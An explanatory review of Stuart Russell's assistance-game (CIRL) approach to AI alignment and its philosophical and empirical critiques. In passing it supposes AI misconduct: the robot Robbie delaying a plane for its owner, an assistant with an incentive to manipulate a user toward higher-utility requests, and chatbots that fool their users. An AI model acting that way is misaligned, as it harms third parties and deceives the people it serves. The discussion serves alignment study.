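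People can't be fully informed, so the machine has to predict what they would want if they knew more. Gabriel points out that this means applying a corrective filter to the preferences it observes. The filter won't remove every harmful goal. On a view that goes back to David Hume, a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly and still want to hurt themselves. Some philosophers reply that it is irrational to pursue worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships, but they disagree about which goals are worthless.

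The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that even well-informed preferences are not the same as welfare. People often prefer things for reasons other than their own good, as when someone gives up a career to look after a sick relative. Satisfying this preference may leave the person worse off. Hausman concludes that preferences are evidence of what is good for people but do not make things good for them. The evidence is reliable only when people choose for their own benefit and are good judges of it.

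Someone may choose to care for another person even though a different life would be better for the carer. This is a strong argument against defining welfare as preference satisfaction, but Russell doesn't need a theory of welfare. What he calls preferences cover everything a person cares about, including other people. A machine that helps the carer is doing what the carer wants, and most people would approve. Preference satisfaction is therefore more plausible as a way of respecting people than as a measure of how well their lives go. Respecting people's preferences can conflict with making their lives go well, as when an addict asks for help getting drugs, and the rules of an assistance game don't determine which should take priority.

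### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People form adaptive preferences by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster explained the idea with Aesop's fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied it to poverty and to the position of women. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, Sen writes that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people from more fortunate backgrounds.

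The argument starts from the claim that people with few opportunities tend to want less because they have stopped hoping for what they lack, not because they have found it worthless. A satisfied preference may therefore reflect low expectations rather than well-being.

Suppose a machine has one college place and one phone to give to two equally able people. Ana grew up expecting to go to college, and she values the place at 10. Maya's family always told her that college was for other people, and she values it at 2. Both value the phone at 3. Giving Ana the place and Maya the phone yields a total of 13, while the reverse yields 5, so a machine that maximizes the total gives Ana the place. It has learned correctly what both people want, but its decision continues the disadvantage that shaped Maya's preferences.

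Russell's films may not help, because Maya would watch them with her present expectations. She might see a happy student and still feel that the life wasn't for her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes such cases from ordinary learning. When people adapt to an oppressive environment, their new preferences are no better informed than their old ones, so a machine can't identify the right preferences just by choosing the best-informed ones.

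On the other hand, almost everyone's preferences adapt to some extent. A footballer who isn't good enough to turn professional may come to love coaching, and this seems sensible. A machine that dismissed contented people's wishes as products of oppression would be insulting and possibly dangerous. Sen and Nussbaum offer a way to avoid this, which is to judge how people are doing partly by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. On this approach, the machine should make sure Maya has a genuine chance to study, then let her decide.

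An assistance game can produce similar behaviour for a while. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine that knows nothing about people's preferences will act to expand their options. But it does so because it is uncertain about what they prefer, and once it has learned that Maya prefers the phone, it has no reason to keep the college place open to her. On the capability approach, her opportunity to go to college matters whatever she currently wants.

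### Preferences for harming others

Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that serves only its owner, Harriet. Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane. Harriet's preferences would rule this out if she cared about other people, but if she doesn't, Robbie has no reason to hold back. Making her legally liable for Robbie's actions would only give it a reason to avoid detection. Russell concludes that a machine should count other people's preferences as well as its owner's, and suggests giving everyone's preferences equal weight.

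Giving everyone's preferences equal weight doesn't solve the problem of malice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) defines as a desire to harm others for the sake of harming them. Suppose ten neighbours mildly dislike Ben, and each gains 0.4 when he loses 2. Their combined gain of 4 exceeds his loss, so a machine that maximises the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences will harm him.

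The economist John Harsanyi, whose version of utilitarianism Russell largely adopts, held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. But in 1977 he argued that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should count for nothing when we judge what is good for society. He reasoned that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else.

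Russell similarly says in *Human Compatible* that machines may need to treat differently those people who actively prefer that others suffer. In slides from one of his talks, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he proposes to "zero out" such preferences and gives sadism, pride and envy as examples.

If Ben's neighbours want to see him suffer and the machine ignores what they would gain from it, the machine leaves him alone. That is the right result, but it doesn't follow from preference satisfaction, because the neighbours' wish is as much a preference as Ben's wish to avoid suffering. To discard one and keep the other, designers need a moral view about which preferences deserve weight, such as Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill.

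The proposal also leaves kind preferences in place, and this too is a moral choice. Suppose a machine can help either Dana or Chloe. Dana would gain 2, and each of her ten friends would gain 0.4 from seeing her happy, for a total of 6. Chloe has no friends and would gain 5. The machine helps Dana if it discounts only ill will, but Chloe if it discounts all feelings about other people's lives. People's preferences are the same under either rule, so they can't determine whether having friends should give someone a stronger claim to help.

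Malice is also hard to define. *David Althaus's Shortform* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy other people's suffering, from fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict suffering on wrongdoers. Fanatics aren't malicious by the encyclopedia's definition, because they want the harm for the sake of what they consider justice. A rule that excluded only malicious wishes would therefore count theirs in full. A broader rule that ignored every wish for someone else to suffer would also ignore a crime victim's wish to see the attacker punished.

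Envy and pride are even harder cases because they affect many ordinary wants. Someone may want a large house partly because it is larger than the neighbours' houses. Economists call such things positional goods because their value depends on other people having less. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists both positional goods and the preferences of evil individuals as open problems.

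A defender of preference satisfaction could reply that most people would prefer machines to ignore malice, so the rule itself comes from preferences. But then Ben's protection depends on what the majority thinks, and in a town of fanatics, most people might want the machine to count their hatred. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a related objection to using people's preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values. Those preferences also express values, so they can conflict too.

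### A machine with no values of its own

Russell wants machines to predict what each person prefers, not to follow a moral code installed in them. He adds that they wouldn't adopt the preferences they learn. For example, a robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but it doesn't become a vegetarian and can cook meat for the neighbors with its owner's permission.

In Gardels's article, Russell extends this answer to whole cultures. An AI that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect communitarian values when its actions affected only communitarians, and individualist values when they affected only individualists. This is a good answer when people's lives don't overlap, but Russell accepts that when they do, someone has to make trade-offs, whether an AI, the United Nations or a company.

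Adding up utilities is one rule for making trade-offs between people, and it isn't neutral. Suppose one plan gives two people utilities of 9 and 2, and another gives each of them 5. From the same preferences, the sum favours the first plan by 11 to 10, while a rule that gives priority to the worse-off person favours the second.

Harsanyi had an argument for adding. In 1955 he proved a theorem that applies if everyone's preferences, and the machine's, satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory. If the machine also prefers whatever everyone else unanimously prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum:

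U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. In the example, the second plan wins if the second person's weight is more than a third larger than the first person's. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should consider each equally likely. This argument is about fairness, and nobody can test it by observing what people choose.

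The first principle also makes human benefit the goal, so Russell's machines give weight to animals only to the extent that people care about them. He thinks it would be hard to justify building machines that care more about animals than people do. Gabriel counts it as an advantage of moral principles that they can cover the welfare of animals, future people and the natural world.

Russell's machine is not designed to value its survival for its own sake or to impose a particular way of life on anyone. These are important safeguards, but its designers still have to decide whose preferences count, which ones to discard and how to combine the rest.

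### Values without a common scale

Some choices may have no correct trade-off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose this person prefers neither option to the other. If they were indifferent, any small advantage, such as a cheaper flight, should settle the matter. So if a cheaper flight makes no difference, they are not indifferent.

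A utility function can't represent the preferences of someone who neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good, because it always ranks one option higher or makes the two equal. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale can measure them, and Isaiah Berlin argued that many fundamental values, such as liberty and equality, are incommensurable.

One objection is that the person does prefer one of the countries but hasn't yet worked out which. The example alone can't rule this out, because someone who suspects that one option is much better, but doesn't know which, would also ignore the price of a flight. More information or a trial visit should eventually settle the question for someone who is merely unsure, but might never settle it if the values have no common scale.

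Economists also expect people to have a complete ranking because others could exploit anyone without one. Suppose the emigrant holds a visa for one country and has no preference between it and a visa for the other. A trader could swap the first visa for the second, then swap the second for the first minus $50. The emigrant would have no objection to either trade but would end up $50 poorer. The emigrant can avoid this loss by refusing anything worse than an option already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites this reply as a reason to think that rational people don't need complete preferences, and also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

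Spizzirri uses incommensurability to object to assistance games. The machine is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but every hypothesis it considers assumes that the person has one, so no evidence could lead it to conclude otherwise. If someone choosing between two countries to live in leans toward one on some days and the other on other days, the machine will infer that the two are worth about the same to that person. It may then choose where the person lives based on the price of a flight.

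Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the machine keep several utility functions at once. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the machine eventually has to act, and then it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask the person. He thinks asking about every decision is impractical on a large scale.

For a decision like emigration, however, a good assistant should ask, and most people rarely face such choices. The objection is more serious for a system that moderates millions of posts and has to balance free expression against safety each time. Spizzirri also goes too far in treating Berlin's view as proof that people have no utility function. The view is influential, but philosophers still disagree about it. A safer conclusion is that designers shouldn't follow the standard game in giving zero probability to the possibility that people have no utility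 function.

### Six possible goals

Gabriel compares six things that a machine serving one person could aim for.

| Goal | What the machine does | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person says | It may take them too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend irrational or harmful things |
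| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | These include self-harming, malicious and adaptive preferences |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | These can still be harmful |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to do it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

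Gabriel classifies assistance games as an approach based on revealed preferences. That fits the 2016 model, in which the machine learns from what people do, but Russell's thought experiment, in which a person chooses between films of two possible future lives, is closer to informed preferences.

Gabriel favours aligning machines with values, because moral principles can combine the other goals. For example, a machine could follow a person's instructions unless doing so would harm someone else. He thinks designers need a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept, and that they don't need to discover the true moral theory first.

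But values are harder to define than preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition as too vague to put into practice. It defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only means to something else. If someone chooses a doctor for her honesty, and wants honesty for its own sake, honesty is one of their values. Preferences between particular doctors would follow from such values, so a machine that learned the values could predict choices it had never seen.

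### Four theses about preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, brings many of these criticisms together. The paper calls the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" and divides it into four theses. Most methods assume at least two of them.

| Thesis | Objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function that represents their preferences | People make systematic errors, and their preferences come from reasons and values that a utility function leaves out | Model people's limited thinking and how they weigh different values |
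| Rational agents maximize expected utility, so AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and the theory can't tell acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones | Build AI systems with a limited scope, or ones that can reason about norms |
| An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, depend on context and other people, and can be harmful | Follow the standards of a good assistant |
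| An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Comparing people's preferences needs a moral justification, and no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner for everyone | Follow norms that the people affected negotiate for each kind of system |

The first objection is partly that a preference does not reveal the reasons behind it. Someone who prefers one film to another may want better acting or just a shorter film, and a machine needs to know which before it recommends another. An assistance game can handle this example by giving acting and length separate weights in θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps but object that it still assumes every value can be traded against every other. They add that some values are too complex to treat as simple features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, a machine has to work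 out what the person being helped was trying to do.

One of the paper's arguments against utility maximization concerns assistants that take many different instructions. Suppose an assistant gets a utility of 10 for writing a short email and 6 for completing a tax return, and maximizes its total utility over time. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for emails. The paper suggests giving the assistant no preference between different sequences of instructions, so that it does each task well but doesn't try to influence the next instruction. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to build this at scale, and that uncertainty about the utility function, as in an assistance game, might also avoid the problem.

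The criticism is much milder for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they willingly trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single reward function may adequately describe what they want. The objections matter most for a general assistant that helps someone for years, which is the kind of machine Russell's principles are meant to make safe.

### Norms for a role

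Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant should follow the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It recognizes that some choices are hard and leaves them to the person. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people too. It might try to calm an angry person who wants to hurt someone, and refuse a direct request to do harm.

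An assistant that met these standards could handle the earlier cases without any calculation. It wouldn't delay the secretary-general's plane, however little Harriet cared about the passengers. It would refuse to harm Ben even if he had a thousand hostile neighbours, and it would give the emigrant information and time to think. Russell's machine can reach the same answers about Harriet and Ben, but only after its designers decide whose preferences to include and which to discard.

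"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that existing training methods already rely partly on standards rather than preferences. Companies that train language models on human feedback often ask people whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. These people are judging the answer against a standard, not saying what they would like for themselves.

The paper argues that the people affected by a system should negotiate the standards it follows. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour the model, but a negotiated norm could give copyright holders a veto. If the people affected can't agree, designers could use the norms those people would hypothetically have agreed on. If a system has little effect on anyone outside the group using it, each group can run its own system.

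This approach still depends on preferences. Its proponents accept that an assistant has to learn what each user wants before it can help, so the approach faces the problems of inferring a reward from behaviour. Negotiators also ask for what they want, and someone like Maya, who expects little, may ask for little. Predicting what people would hypothetically agree to is about as difficult as predicting what they would want if they were better informed.

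Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to limit this dependence by requiring the agreement to be fair. On one account of fairness, everyone must gain compared with a fair starting point. This requires a measure of gain, and preferences are an obvious candidate. On another account, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the norms must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. This relies less on preferences, since the fanatics' wish to hurt people isn't a reasonable ground for rejecting a norm that forbids it. But someone has to judge what is reasonable, and people will disagree about that too.

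A preferentist might say that endorsing a norm is just another preference, since Russell's definition covers everything people care about. This defence makes the first principle hard to refute but much less useful. If the judgement that malice shouldn't count is one more preference, the machine has to weigh it against the malice itself, and the first principle includes no method for doing so.

An assistance game could still represent role norms if θ stood for the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's wants. But the user would no longer know θ in full, because copyright holders and people like Ben would help decide those standards. The machine would have to learn partly from people who are not players in the game.

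## The defence of unrealistic assumptions as a research method

Defenders of assistance games can accept that real people don't fit the model and keep using it. Every scientific model is inaccurate in some ways, and researchers can start with a simple version and improve it later. On this view, the rational person with a fixed reward is an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that makes something easier to understand or prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists fully rational agents among the best-known examples, along with frictionless planes. This defence is good for a theory but weaker for a machine that acts on the theory.

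### Temporary and permanent idealizations

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin described Galilean idealization, in which scientists simplify a problem to make it solvable and later put the complications back. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, for example, ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld then added it, and his version accounted for fine details of hydrogen's spectrum while agreeing with Bohr's for slow electrons. In 2007 Michael Weisberg contrasted this with minimalist idealization, in which a model includes only the main causes of the phenomenon it explains. Scientists don't plan to put the complications back into a minimalist model, because they wouldn't improve the explanation.

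The eight assumptions that assistance games make about people serve different purposes, so one defence doesn't cover them all.

| Assumption about the person | Main purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Acts nearly optimally | Lets researchers calculate the best play | Galilean |
| Knows the game and shares the robot's prior | Lets the players coordinate | Galilean |
| Has a reward that never changes | Lets the robot reduce the past to a distribution over θ | Galilean |
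| Already knows the reward | Makes the robot's ignorance the only ignorance | Minimalist |
| Has the same payoff as the robot | Separates ignorance of the goal from conflicts of interest | Minimalist |
| Has a single reward function | Gives the robot something to maximize | Part of the framework |
| Is separate from the machine | Makes the human a player | Part of the framework |
| Should get what they prefer | Tells designers what to aim for | A moral claim |

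Common payoff is a good example of a minimalist assumption. The off-switch theorem shows that uncertainty alone can give a machine a reason to accept shutdown. Adding sales commissions to the model would describe companies more realistically but make this cause harder to see. Whether the assumption counts as minimalist depends on the model's use, however, since someone building a booking assistant has to include the commissions.

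The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes distortions that nobody can remove without dismantling the model. The single reward function and the separate human player seem to be of this kind. Benavoli and colleagues replaced the single function with several, but their robot then had no single total to maximize. The last assumption in the table is a view about what machines owe people. It doesn't describe anything, so it isn't an idealization, and a more realistic account of people couldn't correct it if it were mistaken.

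McMullin also described causal idealization, in which scientists simplify the world instead of the model. He gives the artificial conditions of an experiment as the typical case, in a passage quoted in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022). The Minecraft study simplified the world this way by giving each participant a blueprint, which separated the assistant's skill at inferring a goal from the question of whether people have one.

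### What survives when the assumptions go

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, quote the philosopher John Earman's test that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealizations do. The incentive to defer partly passes this test. In the earlier example, where the robot is 60 percent sure its action is good, waiting is worth 6 if the person never makes mistakes and 5.9 if they make mistakes 1 percent of the time. Small departures from perfect rationality change the result only slightly, and anyone who knows the error rate can correct for the difference. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar calls such idealizations controllable.

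The assumption that the discount factor is correct is not controllable in this way, given the worst cases that Skalse and Abate found. The guarantee that a machine will ask before acting fails Earman's test when the machine knows things the person doesn't, as in the file-deletion game.

An idealization can also rarely be removed by just reversing the step that introduced it. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, take their examples from economics, which also relies on rational agents. They point out that the causes a model leaves out may depend on one another, so adding one back changes the rest of the model. Suppose someone who always chose news starts choosing gossip. A model that allows mistakes but not changes of taste treats the new choice as a mistake, while one that allows only changes of taste treats it as a change. A model that allows both has to determine how much each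 explains the same choices. Proving a result for people who make mistakes and for people whose tastes change therefore doesn't prove it for people who do both.

Temporary assumptions can also become conventions. Ten years after the original paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still gives both players the same prior, and its stated reason is that the literature does so.

However, critics can ask for too much realism. Luo and Chua argue that no science has a complete description of the world to compare its models with. Bohr's model had some justification in the 1920s, although nobody yet knew what was inside a proton. Researchers can justify a model by comparing it with a somewhat more realistic one and finding where the simpler model stops working. By this standard, the negative results about fallible and partly informed people are progress for the framework as well as criticism of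 it, because they show where its theorems stop applying.

### What proponents say for the framework

An assistance game is more realistic than the fixed-objective approach it was meant to replace, because it assumes less about people. In *Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words*, which describes the work of Russell's laboratory at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Flint treats the older approach as a special case of an assistance game. In that case, the person tells the machine everything about the objective at the start, and the machine never has any reason to doubt it.

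Writing the game down also makes its assumptions easier to find. Carroll and colleagues, for example, could locate the assumption of a fixed reward in a single function, T. Other methods make assumptions about people that are less clearly stated. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, gives a model little incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants, because it rewards individual replies that people rate highly.

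Rohin Shah, who has co-written work on assistance games, values CIRL mainly as a way to state problems. He sees the 2016 paper's algorithm and its results about teaching as examples of what the formalism can do, and doesn't think they are central to AI alignment.

Russell doesn't claim to have a complete account of human psychology either. According to Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, the book lists several unsolved problems about real people. One is that most actions are small parts of long plans. Someone writing a newsletter hasn't just compared writing with becoming a firefighter, so a machine can't infer much about their deepest preferences from the writing. Another is that preferences change. The book suggests that machines might learn people's preferences about which changes are acceptable. Russell expects that solving such problems will require help from psychology and neuroscience.

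### Using the agent model twice

Flint objected that people are only approximately agents with objectives. Shah replied that every system will have a wrong model of something, and that he wants to hear exactly how a system will misbehave before he worries. The proofs about discount factors, private information and changing tastes now show exactly how such a system would misbehave in several cases.

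Flint answered more generally that "we're using the agent model twice". Researchers use it once to understand the machines they build, and they can revise that understanding whenever it fails. They use it again inside the machine, as the machine's model of a human. The machine can revise that model only if its designers have worked out how to let it.

The objection matters because the usual defence of idealizations depends on someone being able to remove them. A physicist can treat the Earth as a point when she calculates its orbit and stop doing so when she studies the tides. A machine that can only represent the Earth as a point will never predict tides, however much data about the sea it receives.

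Suppose a feed's user picks news ten times and then gossip ten times, and people pick the item they currently prefer 90 percent of the time. This record is about 3.5 billion times more likely if the user's tastes changed halfway than if they stayed the same. Even if the designers gave the change a prior probability of one in a million, the machine will favour it by about 3,500 to 1. But if they gave it no probability, the machine will keep treating half the choices as mistakes, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero.

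Designers can therefore build in revisions that they have thought of. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives an assistant a memory of separate beliefs about its user, which the assistant revises as they talk. It can learn that the user has moved house, or that a gift for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste. But it does not revise its idea of what a user is. Spizzirri makes a similar point about Russell's proposal, calling it the strongest version of an "open within closed" approach.

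Shah accepts part of the objection. He thinks it would be correct if someone planned to literally run the optimal solution of a CIRL game, "most egregiously" because CIRL assumes a fixed reward. A more flexible reward might not solve the problem, because a machine could learn that Alice preferred sweet things from 2000 to 2010 and healthy things from 2010 to 2020, and still have no idea what she will want next. But Shah doesn't see why an intelligent system would have to share CIRL's mistake, and he thinks researchers may be able to extend the mathematics beyond ideal agents.

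Flint would rather find a way to help that doesn't treat the recipient as an agent. The plants and animals of a rainforest compete, so the forest has no single goal, yet people can clearly harm or protect it. Shah wasn't persuaded, because he thinks we know how to help a tree by seeing what it tends to do, such as take in water and produce fruit, and this is already close to treating it as having a goal.

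*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tries something like Flint's suggestion with a writing and coding assistant. The assistant is meant to bring people quickly to points where they have many choices. It completes only text that another language model rates as highly predictable, and leaves the important design decisions to the person. Because it doesn't infer a goal, it avoids relying on a wrong theory of what the person wants. But it helps only with the obvious parts of a task, and the person may not want even a predictable next line.

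### Whether learning a goal only restates the problem

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks the framework has a deeper fault than unrealistic assumptions. He wrote that Russell's proposal almost entirely fails to address the main problems he expects on realistic paths to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He called the machine's uncertainty a red herring and wrote that specifying a learning rule that arrives at a good goal is "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal".

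The dieter who eats cake at parties illustrates this. A machine that models the dieter as rational will bring cake, while one that models the dieter as weak-willed will hide it, so designers who choose between these models have in effect chosen the goal. A more realistic human model doesn't solve the problem, because designers can't tell which model is more realistic until they know which behaviour is a mistake.

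A reframing can still be useful if the new problem is easier than the old one. In the Minecraft game, one learning procedure covered all the possible houses, and nobody had to write down each one. But the designers had decided in advance that every possible goal was a house. Ngo's objection is therefore weak for tasks where people can agree on the range of goals, but strong for a machine that has to work out what matters in someone's life.

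In an exchange with Shah, Ngo estimated that CIRL accounts for less than 5 percent, and probably less than 1 percent, of the conceptual work of solving alignment. Shah estimated a chance of about 50 percent that the objection Ngo had cited would cause a serious attempt at the approach to fail. He said that if there were no other objections, those odds would make it "blindingly obvious" that researchers should try. The two estimates are compatible because Ngo was judging how much the framework has achieved, while Shah was judging whether it is worth pursuing.

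Ngo also thought Russell presented his ideas too confidently. Shah answered that Russell was writing for a general audience and says plainly in the book that many problems remain. Ngo had included CIRL in a course he designed, but he later said this was probably a mistake and that he would remove it.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Shah has another objection to assistance games, which he calls "a pretty great framework". They don't seem to offer a solution if advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning, and this is the main reason he doesn't work on them. He describes training as a search for a program that scores well. The program it finds is the intelligent part of the system, so that program would have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But training constrains only the program's behaviour on the training examples. Many programs behave the same way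 on those examples, and only some of them reason like the machine in an assistance game.

Suppose two chatbots both learn to ask before deleting files. One asks because it isn't sure what the user wants, while the other asks whenever a request contains the word "delete". They get the same score in training, but when a user says "tidy up this folder", only the first one asks. Improving the model of the human used in training won't necessarily help, because nothing ensures that the trained chatbot contains that model.

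Shah said he would be much keener on assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. AssistanceZero combines explicit planning with learning, since its designers wrote the planning procedure and a neural network learned the predictions. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the planning after training, the network did just as well alone. Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on an assistance game developed their own ways to share information, seek it and answer questions. These results show that training can produce the right behaviour in the game it uses, but Shah is asking what the program will do elsewhere.

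The same question applies to Laidlaw and colleagues' plan for chatbots. A second language model would judge each conversation against a description of the user's real task, which the chatbot never sees. A chatbot that merely fooled its user would score badly, and a coding assistant would have a reason to look for bugs its user hadn't noticed. This would remove an incentive to deceive users, but it wouldn't determine how the chatbot reasons.

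### What language model assistants do

Research suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce an assistant that asks for clarification when it should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognize ambiguous questions when asked to classify them, but rarely ask for clarification when answering. Giving the models relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

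Models also make the opposite mistake. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), some instructions used verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a message or sending it. Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a medical chart record without checking, while a Claude Opus model asked for an account number it didn't need. *LHAW* (2026) found that, in trials where models asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones in 38 percent of its trials and Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent of theirs.

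In an assistance game, the machine must not only ask questions but also learn the right amount from the answers. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on evidence that arrived over several turns and found departures from rational updating that a correct final answer could hide. In a coin-toss task, larger models sometimes drew conclusions that were too extreme. Newer models have since overtaken those used in these studies, so the rates will become outdated sooner than the distinction between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it.

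Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build the assistance game around a language model instead of hoping that training will put it inside. One of the co-authors is Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also helped write *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their system, REVOIR, works in four steps:

1. The language model proposes several guesses, in ordinary words, about what the user wants, and scores how well each fits the conversation.
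2. The system simulates the user's answers to possible questions.
3. It estimates how much better its response would be after each answer.
4. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

Suppose an assistant is 60 percent sure that "book a table for Friday" means this Friday, not next Friday. The right booking is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. If the booking is final, acting is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong booking, and doing so subtracts only 0.1, acting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should book without asking.

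In a simulated cooking task with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. By contrast, when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had ordinary reasoning models think harder about ambiguous questions, the models generally asked for less clarification and seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer. All the users were simulated, though REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulator, which made the test harder than if the two had matched.

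This partly answers Shah's objection, because the rule for asking is in code anyone can inspect. But the language model still supplies the guesses, the scores and the simulated answers, so the human model is now inside a trained network. That could be an advantage, since guesses in ordinary language can include "the user hasn't decided yet", which a fixed list of reward functions leaves out. It also means nobody can check which possibilities are missing.

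*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) points out that such wrappers leave the language model unchanged and add computation to every turn. The paper instead trains the model to imitate a separate Bayesian program that chooses the most informative question and updates its beliefs after each answer. Earlier training methods took their examples from language models or rules of thumb, so the behaviour they taught was not guaranteed to be close to optimal.

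A model that imitates the Bayesian program well may still match only its choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) therefore compares models with an ideal assistant at three levels: the flight they recommend, the probabilities with which they choose among flights, and their beliefs about what the traveller wants. Shah's objection requires this kind of test, because two programs can recommend the same flight for different reasons. In the task, however, the traveller's preference never changes. A model trained to imitate an assistant for such travellers may also learn to treat preferences as fixed, and that assumption will be much harder to find in a neural network than in the definition of a game.
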